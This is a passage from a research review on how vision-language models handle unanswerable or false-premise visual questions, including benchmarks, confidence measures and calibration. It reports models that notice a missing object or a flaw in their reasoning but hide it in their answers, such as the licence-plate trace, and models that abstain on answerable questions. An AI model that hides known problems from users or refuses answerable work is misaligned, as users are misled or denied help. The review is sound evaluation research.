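Accuracy among in-format replies (the last column) stays between 45% and 49% while overall accuracy varies almost sixfold, so overall accuracy fell because fewer replies were in the required format. Otter showed no sign of being able to judge questions even without the examples, so the examples did not make it worse at this. In six of the eight rows, accuracy among in-format replies was within about a point of 45.2%, the score for always replying "answerable". The two mixed sets of examples gave slightly higher figures, but few of their replies were in format. With about 2,000 test questions, the 49.0% is based on fewer than 300 replies and has a standard error of about three points.

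Whether the examples were answerable or unanswerable also made little difference to accuracy, with three examples or five, as long as all were of one kind. If Otter had been copying the examples' label, five unanswerable examples would have pushed its in-format accuracy towards 55%, but it stayed at 46%. It remains unexplained why mixed examples disrupted the format so much more than uniform ones.

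Some of the replies counted as wrong may have been good. Guo and colleagues mention replies such as "I do not know" and attempts to explain what was strange about the image. In free text, "I do not know" would be an abstention, and an explanation might be the best possible response. The score of 7.2% therefore doesn't measure how often Otter would have misled someone.

### GPT-4V on 100 questions

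The only proprietary LMM in the study was OpenAI's GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepted images. To save money, Guo and colleagues tested it on only 100 randomly selected items.

| Format | No examples | Two examples | Approximate 95% margin for each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 58% | 57% | ±10 points |
| Four options | 38% | 43% | ±10 points |
| Free text | 30% | 28% | ±9 points |

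GPT-4V was clearly better than the open models in free text, where the best open model scored 12.4%, and probably better on multiple choice. Its judgement score is harder to interpret because the margin of error, from 48% to 68%, includes the scores expected from random guessing and from always replying "unanswerable".

The test's 100 questions are too few to show whether GPT-4V gained anything from examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that it gained little, and suggest that it had already been trained on similar tasks. But the drop from 58% to 57% amounts to one question, and the five-point rise on multiple choice is also inconclusive. Even in the most favourable case, where five answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time.

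They had earlier tried ChatGPT, which then accepted only text, by giving it a caption that another model had written for each image. ChatGPT called most questions unanswerable. The captions often left out the objects that the questions were about, so many of these questions probably could be answered from the photograph but not from the caption.

### Hints that revealed the answer

Next, Guo and colleagues added a hint after the question, "If you feel it [reason], you can simply reply 'unanswerable'", with the reason based on the one the workers had given. The hint raised Otter's free-text score from 10.5% to 59.6% with one solved example in the prompt, and from 12.2% to 67.4% with three. OpenFlamingo gained ten points with one example but less than half a point with three, where its score without the hint was already about what it would get by always abstaining.

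The experiment is seriously flawed because only the unanswerable questions came with a hint, since the workers had given no reason for the others. A model could therefore tell which questions to reject by whether a hint was present. If it replied "unanswerable" whenever it saw one, it would score 54.8% without looking at any images. To reach 59.6%, it would need to answer only about one in nine of the remaining questions correctly. Otter's result shows that it could follow a suggestion printed next to the question, but not that explanations help a model recognise an unanswerable one.

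A fair test uses the same instruction for every question, as *Dr. No* did in 2026 with the multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA. Under its instruction, the model had to reply "unanswerable" if a key object was missing, the question made no sense, or the answer required knowledge not in the image.

| Model | Instruction | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral-7B | No | 37.5% | 33.2% |
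| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral-7B | Yes | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | No | 43.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Yes | 43.0% | 16.4% |

With the instruction, LLaVA's abstention recall almost tripled, but it also stopped answering nearly all of the questions it had previously got right. Qwen3.5's results hardly changed. The instruction didn't help either model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

### Abstention training on UNK-VQA

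In the 2024 journal version of their study, Guo and colleagues reported results for two versions of LLaVA-1.6 that they had trained on UNK-VQA, one using the language model Vicuna-13B and the other Mistral-7B. They ended every question with an instruction to give a short answer, or to reply "Unanswerable" if the model could not answer.

| Language model | Judgement before | Judgement after | Free text before | Free text after |
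|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 48.2% | 58.0% | 21.5% | 52.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.2% |

Although the Vicuna version gained 31 points, both versions still scored slightly less in free text after training than a model that replied "Unanswerable" to everything. They may have learned to do roughly that. Based on the figures in *Dr. No*, if 54.8% of the questions are unanswerable, the untrained LLaVA that had been told to abstain would score 54.2% overall, the same as the trained Mistral version. The formats differ, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that an overall accuracy of 54% is compatible with rejecting almost every question, as LLaVA did in *VisionTrap*.

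Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would settle the matter, but Guo and colleagues report only the totals. The Vicuna version's judgement score of 58.0% is better evidence of learning. On 2,000 questions, it is about three standard errors above the score from always giving the same reply, so the improvement is probably real, though small.

The UNK-VQA experiments also included training three smaller models that were not LMMs: UpDn, LXMERT and BLIP. One method added a classifier that decided whether to abstain. The other trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all answers when a question was unanswerable, so that it could abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. The two methods gave almost identical judgement scores for UpDn and LXMERT, and only the classifier was tried with BLIP. The experiments then measured how well the trained models still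 answered the ordinary questions in VQA v2.

| Model | UNK-VQA judgement, with classifier | VQA v2 before training | VQA v2 after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 45.17% | 62.73% | 39.15% | 23.58 |
| LXMERT | 48.50% | 71.35% | 61.50% | 9.85 |
| BLIP | 57.94% | 77.41% | 74.41% | 3.00 |

UpDn lost more than a third of its accuracy and did not learn to recognise unanswerable questions. BLIP judged whether questions were answerable as well as the trained LLaVA with Vicuna-13B did, and lost only three points on VQA v2. Guo and colleagues suggest that larger models, and models that generate their answers instead of choosing from a fixed list, withstand this kind of training better. BLIP differs from the other two in both respects and in its earlier training, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

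The loss could be partly over-refusal and partly forgetting. UpDn's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 80% to 58%, although UNK-VQA contains no yes/no questions and so could not have directly trained it to abstain on them. This suggests forgetting, at least for UpDn. The trained LLaVA models have no VQA v2 scores, so the effect of the training on their VQA v2 accuracy is unknown.

### Scores from 2026

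The models in the original study are now outdated, but newer small models do not score much better. He and Chen reran the original prompts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model from 2025. It scored 52.4% on the judgement and 18.7% on multiple choice. Abstention training on other data raised these scores to 54.8% and 28.2%.

They also tested whether the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, would abstain without being told that it could. A second model classified each reply as an answer or an abstention. Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 50.6% of the 9,832 questions, of which 4,539 were answerable and 5,293 were not. Averaging its accuracy on the two kinds of question gives 53.2%. Together, these figures imply that it abstained on about 19% of the unanswerable questions and 13% of the answerable ones, so it was only slightly more likely to abstain when it should have.

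The wording of the abstention option also affects the results. In *Dr. No*, LLaVA-1.6 chose "Unanswerable" on 33.2% of the unanswerable questions. When the option read "The image does not provide enough information", the figure rose to 46.1%, while accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 32.9%. A third wording, "No listed answer is supported by the image", gave almost the same results as the first. *Dr. No* also proposes a method that changes the model's internal activations directly, which likewise raised abstention but led to fewer correct answers.

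Kim and colleagues looked for signs of answerability that might not appear in a model's reply. They used a version of InstructBLIP with a different language model, Flan-T5-XL, and gave it no further training. Their main score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question receives a higher value than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

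The model's confidence in its own answer scored 0.539. CLIP's measure of similarity between image and question scored 0.543, and no other measure did better. A small neural network trained on InstructBLIP's internal representations scored 0.772 on its training questions but only 0.515 on new ones, so it had mostly memorised the examples.

The experiments also measured how much InstructBLIP's confidence in its original answer fell when the part of the image that the question was about was covered. It fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when a random area of the same size was covered, so the model was using the relevant part of the image. But the size of the drop did not help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones (AUROC 0.500). One reason may be that the software found a usable region in only 55% of the items and the rest were counted as no change, which pulls the AUROC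 towards 0.5. A more basic reason is that a model can rely on the relevant part of the image even when it doesn't contain enough information to answer the question.

The results for confidence varied with the alteration:

| Alteration | AUROC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|
| Image replacement | 0.601 |
| Negation | 0.579 |
| Word replacement | 0.521 |
| Copy-move | 0.517 |
| Object masking | 0.478 |

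Each row is based on 200 answerable and 200 unanswerable questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.03. Scores are clearly better than guessing only for image replacement and negation. Object masking has the lowest score, although people judged it to make questions unanswerable more often than any other alteration. InstructBLIP was about as confident when the object had been blacked out beyond recovery as when the question could still be answered.

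The labels may partly explain why all these scores are so close together. A question could be labelled unanswerable because at least two of three workers found it hard to understand or thought it needed special knowledge, and another three might well have disagreed. Guo and colleagues report that most annotators agreed with one another but give no human accuracy on the test set, so it is hard to know how far above 55% even a very good model could score. The 2026 tests cover only open models with up to about seven billion parameters, so they do not show how a frontier LMM would do.

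## Whether a model's confidence falls when a question cannot be answered

InstructBLIP was about as confident on UNK-VQA's unanswerable questions as on its answerable ones. Other experiments found larger drops in confidence, but they don't all use the same definition of confidence. Several also test whether confidence is lower when an answer is wrong, and a model can give a wrong answer even when the question can be answered from the image.

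### Two meanings of "confident"

A model's answer can be called confident because it contains no hedge such as "probably", or because the model assigns it a high probability. An answer can be confident in the first sense but not the second. For example, the answer "Blue" reads the same whether the model gave it a probability of 95% or 40%.

*TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with videos, gives an example of confident wording on an unanswerable question. Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown two clips of tumbling dice and asked which colour landed face up on the first die. It replied "I don't know" for the clip that showed the answer and "Blue" for the one that didn't. Studies that sort free-text replies into answers and abstentions, such as that of Suresh and colleagues, also measure wording. The studies below mostly measure probabilities instead, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

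### Six measures of confidence

In the formulas, x is the image with the question, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the pieces of text that make up the answer.

- Answer likelihood is the probability of the whole answer: p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | t₁, x) × … Two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Longer answers tend to score lower, so Kim and colleagues use the geometric mean, here 0.85.
- Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible answers: H = −Σ p log p. It is zero when one answer has all the probability. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, computes it over five answer options.
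- Agreement compares several randomly sampled replies to the same question. Repetition is the count of the commonest reply divided by the number of samples. Diversity is 1 − (different replies ÷ samples), so despite its name it rises with agreement.
- Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, so that "blue" and "it's blue" count as one answer, and then computes the entropy of the groups' shares.
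- P(True) comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is correct. It equals p(yes) ÷ [p(yes) + p(no)]. Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, use this measure.
- Stated confidence is a number that the model writes on request. Madhusudhan and colleagues include a prompt that asks for one below the final answer.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), all 2,000 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to ordinary questions from VQA v2 fell into the top bin. Their average confidence was 0.999 and their accuracy was 0.556, so the ECE was 0.443.

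### The same wrong answer ten times

Suppose a model receives the beach photograph, which shows no child, and the question "What colour is the child's hat?" ten times. It might give the same reply every time, or it might vary:

| Ten replies | Repetition | Diversity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" ten times | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Blue" four times, "It's blue" twice, "Red" three times, "Green" once | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

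Every reply in both rows is wrong, but the first row gets the most confident score possible on all three measures. Agreement among replies shows that the model's output is stable. Stability is evidence of correctness only if the model's errors tend to vary.

Sampling settings can hide what little uncertainty there is. If "blue" has a probability of 95% and "red" 5%, ten samples at a temperature of 1 will all be "blue" 60% of the time. Experimenters often sample at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the most likely answer even more likely and raises that figure to 86%.

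*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can repeat the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. In one example, a model called a bag a "pouch" in every sample. The paper examined questions about misleading pictures that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, was low wherever the model's internal representation of the picture was sharply peaked. Altering the picture slightly and pooling the answers revealed more disagreement. However, these questions had right answers, and the method may not work as well on questions that have none. A model asked about a hat that isn't in a beach photo might well invent the same blue hat for every altered version.

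### Likelihood and sampling on two datasets

In *Selectively Answering Visual Questions*, Eisenschlos, Maina and colleagues (2024) compared likelihood and agreement as measures of confidence on VizWiz and UNK-VQA. They tested LLaVA 13B without examples and Flamingo 3B with four examples, one of them unanswerable. They also tested BLIP-2 on VizWiz. Two text-only models, PaLM 2 and Falcon, received four examples and human-written captions in place of the VizWiz photographs. The prompt included an instruction to reply "unanswerable" when there was too little information. Each confidence score based on sampling used ten replies generated at a temperature of 0.7.

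They also proposed a score called Avg BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in each pair of sampled replies overlap and weights each comparison by likelihood. Under this score, "system restore" and "a system restore" partly agree.

The AUROC scores below show how well each measure ranked right answers above wrong ones on VizWiz, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing:

| Model | Questions answered | Right when answering | Likelihood | Repetition | Diversity | Avg BLEU |
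|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 13B | 34% | 61% | 0.688 | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.705 |
| Flamingo 3B | 72% | 20.5% | 0.887 | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.881 |
| BLIP-2 | 11% | 39% | 0.660 | 0.758 | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| PaLM 2, captions | 79% | 34% | 0.575 | 0.727 | 0.750 | 0.736 |
| Falcon, captions | 87% | 18.5% | 0.738 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.851 |

Likelihood was the worst measure for both text-only models. Among the LMMs, it was the best for Flamingo, about as good as the others for LLaVA, and the worst for BLIP-2. Eisenschlos and colleagues conclude that no measure was clearly the best, and recommend Avg BLEU because it was close to the best in most cases.

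Some of these differences are based on few answers. The published percentages all fit totals of 183 answers for LLaVA and 61 for BLIP-2, which suggests that both models were tested on about 540 questions instead of the full 4,000. If so, the standard error of the AUROC is about four points for LLaVA and seven for BLIP-2. Avg BLEU's main gain for LLaVA was that it kept 33.3% of the answers at 80% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for repetition. With a total of 183, that would be a difference of nine answers.

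On UNK-VQA, LLaVA's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.61 on all four measures, and Flamingo's ranged from 0.69 for diversity to 0.72 for likelihood. InstructBLIP scored lower on the same dataset, at 0.54, but its score compared answerable with unanswerable questions. Eisenschlos and colleagues scored only the questions that the model answered, and its wrong answers include ordinary mistakes on answerable questions. LLaVA answered 65% of the questions, and about 55% of UNK-VQA is unanswerable, so at least 30% of its answers were to unanswerable questions. The paper doesn't report confidence separately for those answers.

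### Whether images or examples improve calibration

Eisenschlos and colleagues also conclude that likelihood is better calibrated in models that see the image than in text-only models. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images, because it used different models that answered different shares of the questions. Falcon's likelihood also had a higher AUROC than LLaVA's.

Comparisons of the same model with and without images give mixed results. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) measured models' stated confidence on text-only and image versions of Visual SimpleQA. With images, expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.117 to 0.085 for OpenAI's o3 and from 0.112 to 0.069 for o4-mini. It rose for o1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 (from 0.153 to 0.275) and Qwen2-VL-7B (from 0.454 to 0.603).

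Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, replaced images with accurate descriptions and found that LLaVA was more confident when given the text. The gap was large before visual instruction tuning but small afterwards. They also added noise to photographs of animals and plants, and confidence generally fell as the noise increased. So confidence falls when an image is degraded, at least when the damage affects the whole picture.

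These studies contain no comparable evidence on the effect of few-shot examples. Eisenschlos and colleagues never varied the number of examples, and the model tested without examples was a different one.

### Confidence when the evidence is missing

Chandu and colleagues built CertainlyUncertain, a dataset of 178,000 questions, about half of them unanswerable. For some questions, they erased the relevant object from a photograph and filled the gap with plausible background, so the question could be answered from the original photograph but not from the edited one. For others, GPT-4 wrote an answerable and an unanswerable question from the same caption. The unanswerable questions may, for example, require outside knowledge, require a prediction, or be ambiguous.

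| Qwen-VL-Chat | Accuracy | Abstention F1 | ECE, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.9% | 66.1% | 0.79 |
| With a threshold on confidence | 66.9% | 73.4% | 0.62 |
| After abstention training on the dataset | 78.6% | 85.5% | 0.31 |

Always abstaining would give an F1 of about 66%, the same as the unchanged model. The ECE of 0.79 is very high. Chandu and colleagues report that models were often too confident in answers to unanswerable questions and not confident enough when they correctly replied "I don't know", and both errors raise the ECE. Abstention training reduced the ECE most. It also lowered the VQA v2 score by three points, but mixing in LLaVA's ordinary training data eliminated that drop.

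They also introduced confidence-weighted accuracy, which adds a reply's confidence, P(True), to the score if the reply is right and subtracts it if the reply is wrong. A reply with probability p of being right and confidence c adds c(2p − 1) on average. When p is above one half, this is highest at c = 1, so the score rewards overconfidence. Qwen-VL-Chat scored 13.5%, but would have scored at least 27.7% with full confidence in every reply.

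A more direct test is to remove the image. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) did this with DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, and the stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.926 to 0.698. That is still high for problems whose pictures are missing, and the model got only 49% of them right even with the pictures.

Xiao and colleagues then trained the model to state separate confidences for what it saw and how it reasoned. The training penalised the squared difference between the combined confidence and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. This penalty is lowest on average when confidence equals the true chance of being right. After training, the model's stated confidence was 0.834 with the image and 0.218 without it.

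Even so, the stated confidence may not reflect what the model wrote about the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the text before it in an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family. In the vision part of the test, the distribution of confidence scores hardly changed in about 64–73% of cases before this kind of training and 70–79% after it.

Results are harder to interpret when only part of the evidence is removed. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with six. Average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, which Ortiz takes as a failure to track the evidence. But the error rate also rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so most questions evidently remained answerable, and a small fall in confidence was about right. Showing only the first half of each video gives better support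 for Ortiz's claim, because accuracy fell by five points while the average probability of the chosen option fell by one.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that each question was about. Across six LMMs and three tests, the probabilities for the next piece of text barely changed on 40% to 97% of the questions. Some blurred objects may have remained recognisable, or the rest of the picture may have revealed the answer. But the blur did affect the image encoders. On 83 of these questions, probes on the encoders could tell blurred from clear images with 72–79% accuracy, while the models' top choice changed on only 2–11%.

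### What a threshold on confidence can repair

A confidence threshold helps when right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. When all frames were available, Ortiz cut Gemini's error rate from 23.6% to 9.4% by accepting only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.71, which left 63.7% of the questions answered. On CertainlyUncertain, a threshold improved accuracy by three points, though Chandu and colleagues had to search values up to 0.99 because the models were so confident.

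If a model's confidence is consistently too high but ranks its answers well, rescaling it can fix the ECE. For LLaVA on the VizWiz test, Avg BLEU had the best AUROC and the worst ECE, and Eisenschlos and colleagues note that rescaling would correct the ECE. Rescaling can't improve a poor ranking because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

On UNK-VQA, the problem is that confidence ranks answerable questions barely above unanswerable ones. InstructBLIP's AUROC was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. If confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of question, a threshold that rejected half of the unanswerable questions would also reject 44% of the answerable ones. If the test had equal numbers of each, 47% of the questions that the model still answered would be unanswerable.

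A confidence threshold also can't catch errors made with the highest confidence, because any threshold that rejected them would reject nearly every other answer too. Zhang shows six questions that three LMMs all answered wrongly with a probability above 0.99, including some where they denied that a visible object was there.

A single score may also discard useful information. *The First to Know* (2024) trained a linear classifier on an LMM's scores for every possible first token of its reply, rather than only the most likely one, and reports that this helps recognise unanswerable visual questions.

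## Questions about absent objects, and questions containing a negation

If a photograph shows no dog, the correct answer to "Is there a dog?" is no. The question "What colour is the dog?" presupposes that there is one, so the model should abstain. LMMs that correctly answer the first question will often still name a colour in response to the second.

Li, Du and colleagues introduced POPE, an early benchmark for existence questions, in 2023. It has 3,000 questions about 500 everyday photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. Because "no" can be a correct answer, POPE measures recognition rather than abstention. In 2024 Lovenia and colleagues introduced NOPE, whose questions presuppose an absent object, as do those in one category of the later MoHoBench. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) note in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* that such questions don't ask whether the object is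 present, so the model has to notice its absence unprompted.

### Absent objects that resemble something in the picture

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked both kinds of question about the same photographs in *PVFH-Bench*. They took 258 images from COCO and used an LMM, Qwen3.5-Plus, to pick a clearly visible object in each and the absent object most easily mistaken for it. In one photograph, someone on a bench holds a folded newspaper, and the absent object is a magazine. Each image has four questions, two about whether an object is present and two about the position or size of an absent object.

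The table shows average accuracy for ten models from the Qwen, Seed, Gemma and Llama families, and for the five that Wang and colleagues also tested with step-by-step reasoning. The kettle is an example of an unrelated absent object.

| Question | Right response | Ten models, no reasoning | Five models, no reasoning | Same five, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the newspaper in the image?" | Yes | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
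| "Is the magazine in the image?" | No | 76.0% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| "Is the kettle mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" | There is no kettle | 71.9% | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" | There is no magazine | 45.2% | 60.9% | 40.2% |

On the same pictures, the ten models scored 31 points lower when asked where the magazine is than when asked whether it is there. Without reasoning, scores on questions about the lookalike's position ranged from 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 1.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B both scored 58.1%, although they score about 89% on POPE. The benchmark has no question about whether the kettle exists, so it can't measure the effect of a false premise when the object resembles nothing in the picture.

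Some of these errors may be charitable readings. A person asked about "the magazine" might assume a slip of the tongue and answer for the newspaper, and "the lower half" would then be correct. The scoring counts that reply as wrong unless it also says there is no magazine. This seems fair if the person asking can't see the picture, but less so if they can. That explanation doesn't apply to the kettle, yet the ten models still accepted the premise 28% of the time.

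The scores also depend on how the judge grades replies that deny the object is there but then give a position anyway. Qwen3.5-Flash, the LMM that graded the answers, agreed with a human on 92% of 50 sampled replies about the lookalike's position. When GPT-5.4-mini regraded everything, Qwen3.5-Plus lost less than three points on this question, but Seed-2.0-Lite fell from 68.6% to 54.3%. Seed-2.0-Lite often gave such contradictory replies, and GPT-5.4-mini graded them more strictly.

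### From a false premise to an answer

Reasoning slightly improved the five models' answers about whether the lookalike was present, but made all five worse, by 14 to 38 points, at rejecting a question about its position. For the two Qwen3-VL models, reasoning may not be the only cause, because the "Thinking" versions were trained separately. The two Seed models let users set the amount of reasoning, and increasing it brought no steady improvement.

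Two of Qwen3.5-Plus's reasoning traces show how this can happen. When asked which half of the image the magazine was in, the model first described the paper as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then located the paper and replied that the magazine was in the lower half.

The question in the other trace was whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. The model looked for a plate and confidently concluded that there was none. The trace continues, "But I have to answer the question." The model then considered two other signs that the user might have meant, one on each side. It chose the "For Rent" sign and replied that the licence plate was to the right, without mentioning that the plate was missing.

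Wang and colleagues propose a sequence that covers both cases:

1. The question presents the absent object as something to be located.
2. The model searches the image for anything related to it.
3. It substitutes a real object for the absent one.
4. It answers the question using the real object's position.

The magazine error could have begun with poor recognition, since the model did not clearly identify the paper. Recognition did not cause the licence-plate error, because the model had already established that the object was absent. It would have avoided that error by treating the absence as a reason to abstain.

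The second kind of failure seems to be common. In more than two thirds of the cases where a reasoning model answered wrongly about the lookalike's position, the same model had correctly said that the lookalike was not in the image. These models got about 60% of the position questions wrong, so on roughly 40% of the images they denied that the object was there and then gave its position. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort these cases by cause, and the most common cause was that the LMM had used the visible object as evidence for the absent one.

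On 50 images, they also measured attention, which governs how much each part of the input influences the next piece of text. While the model wrote its answer, average attention to the real object was 17% higher for the position question than for the existence question. This is weak evidence for the sequence, because attention varied much more than that from one piece of text to the next, and a model that had charitably read "magazine" as "newspaper" would also attend to the newspaper.

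### Removing the object from the photograph

If an LMM bases its answer on the image, removing the object it is asked about should change the answer. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng tested this with 120 pairs of images from the GQA-Inpaint dataset and 115 from OBER. Each pair had an original image and a copy edited to remove an object, and they checked by hand that nothing of the same kind remained in the copy. The questions were about details of the object, such as its colour, number or location. Such questions are harder than ones about something unrelated to the scene, because the rest of the scene can still make the missing object seem likely.

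Qwen3-VL-30B answered each question five times under three prompts. The first contained only the question and a request for a short answer. The second added an instruction to review the image carefully. The third included an instruction to check that the image contained the object in question and to say so if it did not.

| Prompt | GQA-Inpaint: object removed | GQA-Inpaint: object present | OBER: object removed | OBER: object present |
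|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 37.2% | 96.3% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Review the image carefully | 39.0% | 95.5% | 79.8% | 99.0% |
| Verify the named object | 83.2% | 89.3% | 95.8% | 94.8% |

When given only the question, Qwen3-VL-30B still described the removed object in 63% of its replies on GQA-Inpaint. Telling it to look carefully made almost no difference there, though it helped on OBER. Telling it to check for the object raised its score by 46 points on the edited images but lowered it by seven points on the originals. Without any added instruction, Gemma 4 answered 80% of all GQA-Inpaint questions correctly, compared with 67% for Qwen3-VL-30B.

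This is a better tradeoff than LLaVA's on UNK-VQA, where a general instruction to reply "unanswerable" led it to reject almost everything. The models and questions differ, so the wording may not be the only reason for the better result. But the instruction to verify the object makes the model first check whether the object is present, which LMMs are relatively good at. It also explicitly allows the model to say that the object is absent, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

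Qwen3-VL-30B contained information that the object was missing before it began its reply. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so a router at each layer sends each piece of text to a few of 128 small networks. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng trained a probe on the router's probabilities for the word that named the object. On new GQA-Inpaint images, the probe separated absent from present objects with an AUROC of 0.999, while a probe given only the word scored 0.5. Overall accuracy was 89.0% when they added the verification instruction only to questions where the probe predicted an absence, compared with 86.3% when they added it to every question.

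The near-perfect score probably overstates how well the probe would work on other datasets. In GQA-Inpaint, the images missing the object were the edited ones, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise signs of editing. On OBER, its AUROC was 0.81.

### Photographing the scene again

Tripathi (2026) built *VB*, the Visibility Benchmark, by photographing each of 100 scenes twice instead of editing images digitally. The second photograph changes one thing that affects what can be seen. For example, the photographer might move closer to a sign or shift an object that was blocking the view. Each question presents a claim about visibility, such as "Is the sign text clearly readable in this photo?", and the model must call the claim true or false, or abstain.

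In the main test, the original claim is false. Changing the photograph or reversing the wording of the question makes it true. Each flip rate below is the share of scenes a model got right after a change, counting only those it also got right before the change.

| Model | Right on original, out of 100 | Flip rate, new photograph | Flip rate, new wording | Abstentions, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
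| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 66% | 87% | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 80% | 89% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 74% | 89% | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 79% | 84% | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79 | 57% | 67% | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59 | 42% | 64% | 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 | 51% | 49% | 30 |
| InternVL3-8B | 59 | 61% | 37% | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 31% | 18% | 50 |

The best models usually changed their answer when the evidence changed, but even GPT-4o didn't for one new photograph in five. With about 75 scenes per model, each flip rate has a standard error of around five percentage points. Low flip rates don't necessarily mean that a model missed the visual change. A model that always replied "false" would be right on every original and have flip rates of zero, and Qwen3-VL-8B's results tend toward this pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B also gave 49 replies in an unreadable format.

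All 300 questions have a true or false answer, so every abstention in the table is an over-refusal. GPT-5 abstained on 26% of them. It was right on 85% of the questions it answered, the highest share of any model, but because it abstained so often, it gave fewer correct answers overall than GPT-4o.

Like POPE, this test uses direct questions about visibility, so a good score doesn't show that a model would avoid making up the text of an unreadable sign.

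### Flaws that nobody mentions

In ordinary use, people don't warn a model that a question rests on a false premise. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 3,146 flawed inputs from exam-style problems in nine subjects. They made the wording vague, introduced contradictions, removed needed information or asked for something that no evidence could settle. In one example, the question asks for a structure at the base of the skull, but the image is a geometric diagram. GPT-5.2 confidently named a structure, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the mismatch and asked for clarification.

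On average, the 14 models pointed out the flaw in 33.2% of cases. The figure was 60.0% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 40.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 37.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 28.2% for GPT-5.2 and 14.9% for the lowest scorer, Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision. Only an explicit statement that something was wrong counted, so a model that silently corrected a mistake got no credit. The test contains no inputs without flaws, so it can't show whether Qwen3-VL-235B is better at finding flaws or simply objects more often.

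Scores varied widely with the type of flaw. A combined score for noticing a flaw, explaining it and responding usefully averaged 65.4 out of 100 for questions that no evidence could settle, such as predictions about an unknowable future. It averaged 26.4 for missing information, 21.0 for contradictions and 12.9 for vague wording. GPT-5.1 scored 87.5 on the unknowable questions but 7.2 on contradictions, which it could have found only by comparing the inputs.

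As with the licence plate, models often noticed a problem and then left it out of the reply. Li and colleagues compared the reasoning and final replies of five models. On average, the reasoning identified 47% of the flaws, but the replies mentioned only 28%. Of the flaws a model noticed in its reasoning, 46% were missing from its reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 28% of the flaws it noticed, and Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision left out 68%.

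### Misreading "not"

A model can also go wrong by overlooking a negation, which is a different fault from failing to abstain. For the beach photograph of the dog with the red ball, the two faults would look like this:

| Question | Good response | Bad response | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which is the dog not carrying, a ball or a stick?" | "A stick." | "A ball." | The model ignored "not". |
| "What is the dog not carrying?" | "Many things. Which did you have in mind?" | "A stick." | The reply is true, but so are countless others. |
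| "Why is the child not wearing a hat?" | "There is no child." | "It is a warm day." | The model accepted a false premise. |

A model can score low on UNK-VQA's negated questions because it misreads the negation or because it fails to abstain. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) isolated misreading in *NegVQA* by offering two options, one of which is always right. They had GPT-4o negate 7,379 questions from existing tests, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" The original right answer became the wrong option, and one of the original wrong answers became the right one.

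All 20 LMMs did worse on the negated questions than on the originals, by an average of 29.7 points. The best, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 92.2% on the originals and 72.7% on the negated versions, where guessing would score 50%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100.

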